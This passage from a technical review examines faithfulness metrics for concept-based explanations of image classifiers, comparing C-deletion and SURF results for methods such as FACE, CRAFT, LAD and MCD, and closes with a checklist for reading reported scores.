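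The other sweep varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. C-deletion rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, while the Gini index kept rising. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as improved faithfulness and sparsity, but both measures rise with the number of concepts even if the explanation stays the same. In the next table, two equally important concepts decide every prediction, and accuracy drops from 100% to zero when the second one is deleted.

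| Concepts in the dictionary | C-deletion | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These numbers also rise steeply and then flatten out, although the extra concepts do nothing. To tell whether a larger dictionary is better, the tester has to compare the number of deletions before accuracy collapses, not the area.

### Low scores on CelebA

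With the same network, C-deletion on CelebA was only 0.635 for FACE, 0.604 for CRAFT and 0.365 for ICE, although FACE's C-insertion score was as high as on COCO. The four classes were black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on fewer features, so inserting a few concepts restored the prediction but removing them didn't fully disrupt it.

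Relying on few features would explain the insertion scores. But if the ranking is right, those features are deleted first, so accuracy should fall early.

Another possible explanation is that images of the class with the largest bias count as correct even with no concepts left. If they stay correct throughout and all other images become wrong at the first deletion, the average score for four equally common classes is 0.75 × 25/26 = 0.72. FACE's 0.635 is 88% of that, while its ImageNet score is 93% of the maximum of 0.96. Much of the difference between the datasets could therefore come from the number of classes. Scoring each class separately would show whether one of them hardly drops.

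### Anchoring concepts in language

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) tested FACE again in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, this time against Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method whose concepts have names from the start. LAD works in four steps.

1. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat.
2. CLIP measures how well each phrase matches each part of an image, with a small red circle marking the part.
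3. LAD fixes these matches as the concept coefficients and learns only the directions that best rebuild the network's activations.
4. For a new image, it keeps the directions and estimates non-negative coefficients from the network's own activation.

Because of step 4, the deletion test doesn't use CLIP's matches for the test image. A high score shows that the network depends on a direction, but not that the label "pointy ears" describes it.

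| Images and network | LAD | FACE | CRAFT | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, DenseNet-121 | 0.954 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.455 |
| ImageNet (500 classes), ResNet-34 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.545 |
| Places365 scenes, ResNet-50 | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.828 | 0.631 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3-Large | 0.946 | 0.781 | 0.804 | – |
| Skin lesions, ConvNeXt-Small | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.366 | – |

The ImageNet row shows that scores from different papers are barely comparable. FACE scored 0.891 in its own paper and 0.939 here, with the same type of network and number of concepts but 500 classes instead of ten. The difference of 0.048 is larger than the 0.037 between FACE and LAD in this table, and about four times the standard deviation of 0.011 that Bhusal and colleagues gave for FACE. That standard deviation covers repeated runs but not the choice of classes.

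Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's lead on retinal photographs to the signs of eye disease being small and localised, which lets named concepts capture them well. If they used the same formula as Bhusal and colleagues, the highest possible score with 25 concepts would be 0.962, and no 25-concept score in their paper exceeds it. LAD's 0.954 would then mean that the first deletion alone leaves at most about a fifth of the images correctly classified, so the score would give almost no information about how LAD ranked the other 24 concepts.

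The retinal average also leaves out the "normal" class. If the head predicts "normal" when no concepts remain, accuracy can fall to zero on every disease class, whereas it couldn't fall to zero on every CelebA class.

CRAFT and FACE score low on MobileNetV3-Large largely because their reconstructed activations preserve only 83.9% and 85.6% of the original predictions, respectively. Under the same formula, this limits their scores to 0.81 and 0.82. CRAFT's score of 0.804 is therefore close to its limit, and LAD's lead comes from better reconstruction rather than a better concept ranking.

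For skin lesions, Akash and colleagues found that LAD's concepts mostly lay on the border of the lesion. They argue that deleting these concepts leaves the evidence inside the lesion intact. But the reconstruction from LAD's 25 concepts preserved all the original predictions, so together the concepts must carry enough evidence for those predictions. LAD's low C-deletion score could also come from redundant concepts, a poor deletion order or the head's default class.

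They also applied LAD to a vision transformer and got a C-deletion score of 0.02. They don't consider this score comparable with the others because the head predicts from a separate class token, which still held information from the original image after they deleted the concepts.

#### What the language anchor adds

Akash and colleagues tested whether the language matters by replacing the fixed coefficients with ones that ordinary NMF learned from the same activations. C-deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507 on ImageNet, although the reconstructions preserved every prediction. They conclude that the language anchor steers the method towards directions that the classifier uses.

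The fall is large, but the coefficients lose both their link to language and their fixed values, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Testing fixed coefficients from shuffled or unrelated phrases would separate the two effects. FACE also scored 0.939 on the same images without using any language, so a high score doesn't require a language anchor.

LAD's score also rose with the number of concepts, from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.956 with 100. As a percentage of the maximum score for each number of concepts, it rose from 95% to 97%.

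### SURF: rebuilding the output instead of deleting

Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which Kumar and Ahuja propose in place of deletion tests, deletes nothing. It uses the explanation to predict the model's logits and measures the error. For class c, the prediction is

ŷ_c = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₖuₖ

where u₁ to uₖ are the coefficients of that class's concepts and α₁ to αₖ are the importance scores that the method gave them. Kumar and Ahuja chose a weighted sum because it resembles the calculation a reader would do with the explanation. SURF then reports two errors:

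- the average absolute difference between real and predicted logits, over all classes and images
- half the sum of the absolute differences between real and predicted probabilities, averaged over images (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible)

The logit error and the probability error compensate for each other's weaknesses. The logit error gives the predicted class no more weight than any other, and the probability error can stay small even if the logits of unlikely classes are badly wrong.

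SURF depends on the size of the importance scores, but C-deletion does not. In the St Bernard example, using the concept weights of 1.5, 2.5 and 0.1 as importance scores gives a logit of 5.9, close to the actual logit of 6.15. Using the Sobol indices of 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 instead gives about 1.6. C-μFidelity also depends on the size of the scores, but because it is a correlation, it doesn't change if all the scores are too small by the same factor.

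### The randomisation check

A faithfulness measure should give a worse result when an explanation becomes more random. Kumar and Ahuja checked this with a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes in the Caltech-101 collection. They began with an explanation that was perfect by construction. Each class had one concept, which was the direction of the class's weights in the final layer, and the concept's importance was the length of that weight vector. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts with random ones too.

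The check covered SURF and two earlier measures. ICE's measure rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs the original head on the result. The measure from ConceptSHAP, another concept method, trains a small network to rebuild the activation. The table gives the probability error, which should rise from left to right.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
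|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF passed, because the other two measures never use the importance scores and so can't detect random ones. The choice of error also matters, because accuracy alone would have made an explanation with random importances look nearly perfect. With those importances, SURF's sum still picked the same class as the model for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were far off.

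Kumar and Ahuja didn't run this check on C-deletion, so it provides no evidence that deletion fails. With one concept per class, only one order is possible. With several concepts, random importances would produce random orders, which C-deletion can detect. C-deletion might not detect random concepts, because even a meaningless dictionary has an optimal ranking at the final layer. A tester can run the check with random importances and with random concepts before trusting a C-deletion result.

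### No method was faithful in the SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. The last row of the table gives results from the randomisation check for comparison.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
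| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and CRAFT's two errors were about as large as those of random concepts. But they don't specify how small the errors must be for an explanation to count as faithful, so their ranking of the methods is easier to defend than their conclusion that all seven are unfaithful.

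The sparse autoencoder was also the most faithful on two other networks, with a probability error of 0.226 on an InceptionV3 and 0.567 on a VGG11. Whether CRAFT or ICE is more faithful on the VGG11 depends on the error measure. Kumar and Ahuja report a smaller logit error for CRAFT than for ICE (2.50 against 3.58) but a larger probability error (0.844 against 0.616).

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. First, most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts reconstruct other images badly. SURF exposes this because it tests the logits of all classes on every image. Second, most of the methods don't require the concepts to reproduce the logits. MCD's contributions do add up to the logit, but only if they include the residual, which Kumar and Ahuja set to zero because people can't interpret it.

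Part of CRAFT's error probably comes from the units of its importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja calculated MCD's scores from the head's weights but kept Sobol indices for CRAFT and TCAV scores for ICE. Neither is on the scale of a logit, as the St Bernard example shows. Testing the Sobol indices is fair if readers see them in the explanation, but it doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts are worse than MCD's. A tester could check that by rerunning SURF on CRAFT's dictionary with concept weights from the head.

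### HU-MCD against MCD

Deletion and SURF give conflicting results for HU-MCD and MCD. HU-MCD finds its concepts in image segments and uses the average number of segments per image to set the number of concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues used C-deletion and C-insertion to support their claim that HU-MCD is more faithful than earlier methods, including MCD.

With five concepts per class, HU-MCD also did better on SURF. But when Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, MCD and HU-MCD both improved and then levelled off, and MCD overtook HU-MCD. They suggest choosing the number of concepts at which the curve levels off. For CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, adding concepts did little to improve at least one of the two errors or made it worse.

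The tests measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other outright. Grobrügge and colleagues deleted image regions with the same kind of masking that HU-MCD uses to find its concepts, which may suit HU-MCD's concepts better than MCD's. SURF leaves the image unchanged and measures how well the concepts predict the whole image's logits. A result at one number of concepts also can't show which method is more faithful in general.

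### Choosing between SURF and deletion

SURF is the stronger test at the final layer if the explanation shows importance scores as well as a ranking. It covers every class and never gives the network an unrealistic activation. It also penalises a dictionary that can't reproduce the network's output, a failure that C-deletion can miss if its curve starts at the reconstruction.

But a perfect SURF score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The perfect explanation in the randomisation check had a single concept for "St Bernard", the network's own direction for that class, so it reproduced the logits exactly without explaining anything. Kumar and Ahuja recommend combining SURF with a test of whether people understand the concepts.

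SURF also requires a linear layer after the concepts. At earlier layers, a fixed importance score can't describe how a concept affects the output, so Kumar and Ahuja leave them to future work. Deletion still works at these layers, provided the tester deals with unrealistic activations.

### Checklist for reading a reported score

1. Find the formula and check whether high or low is good. For the FACE formula, divide the score by its maximum, which is the starting accuracy times k/(k + 1) for k concepts.
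2. Check whether the methods share a dictionary. If they don't, read the result as a comparison of whole methods.
3. Compare the number of concepts, layer, recorded score, baseline and images. Don't compare scores from different papers unless all of these match.
4. Look for the accuracy of the reconstructions before any deletion.
5. Look for the accuracy after the last deletion, especially with fewer than about ten classes.
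6. Look for random orders of the same concepts. Without them, even a steep curve may owe nothing to the ranking.
7. Check how much importance the top concept holds. If it dominates, look for a second test that leaves it in place.
8. Find out who tuned what. A method whose settings the researchers chose by C-deletion needs a fresh set of images for the final score.
9. See what the error bars cover. Repeated runs on ten classes don't show how much the score would change with ten others.
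10. If the explanation shows importance scores as numbers or bars, look for C-μFidelity or SURF as well.
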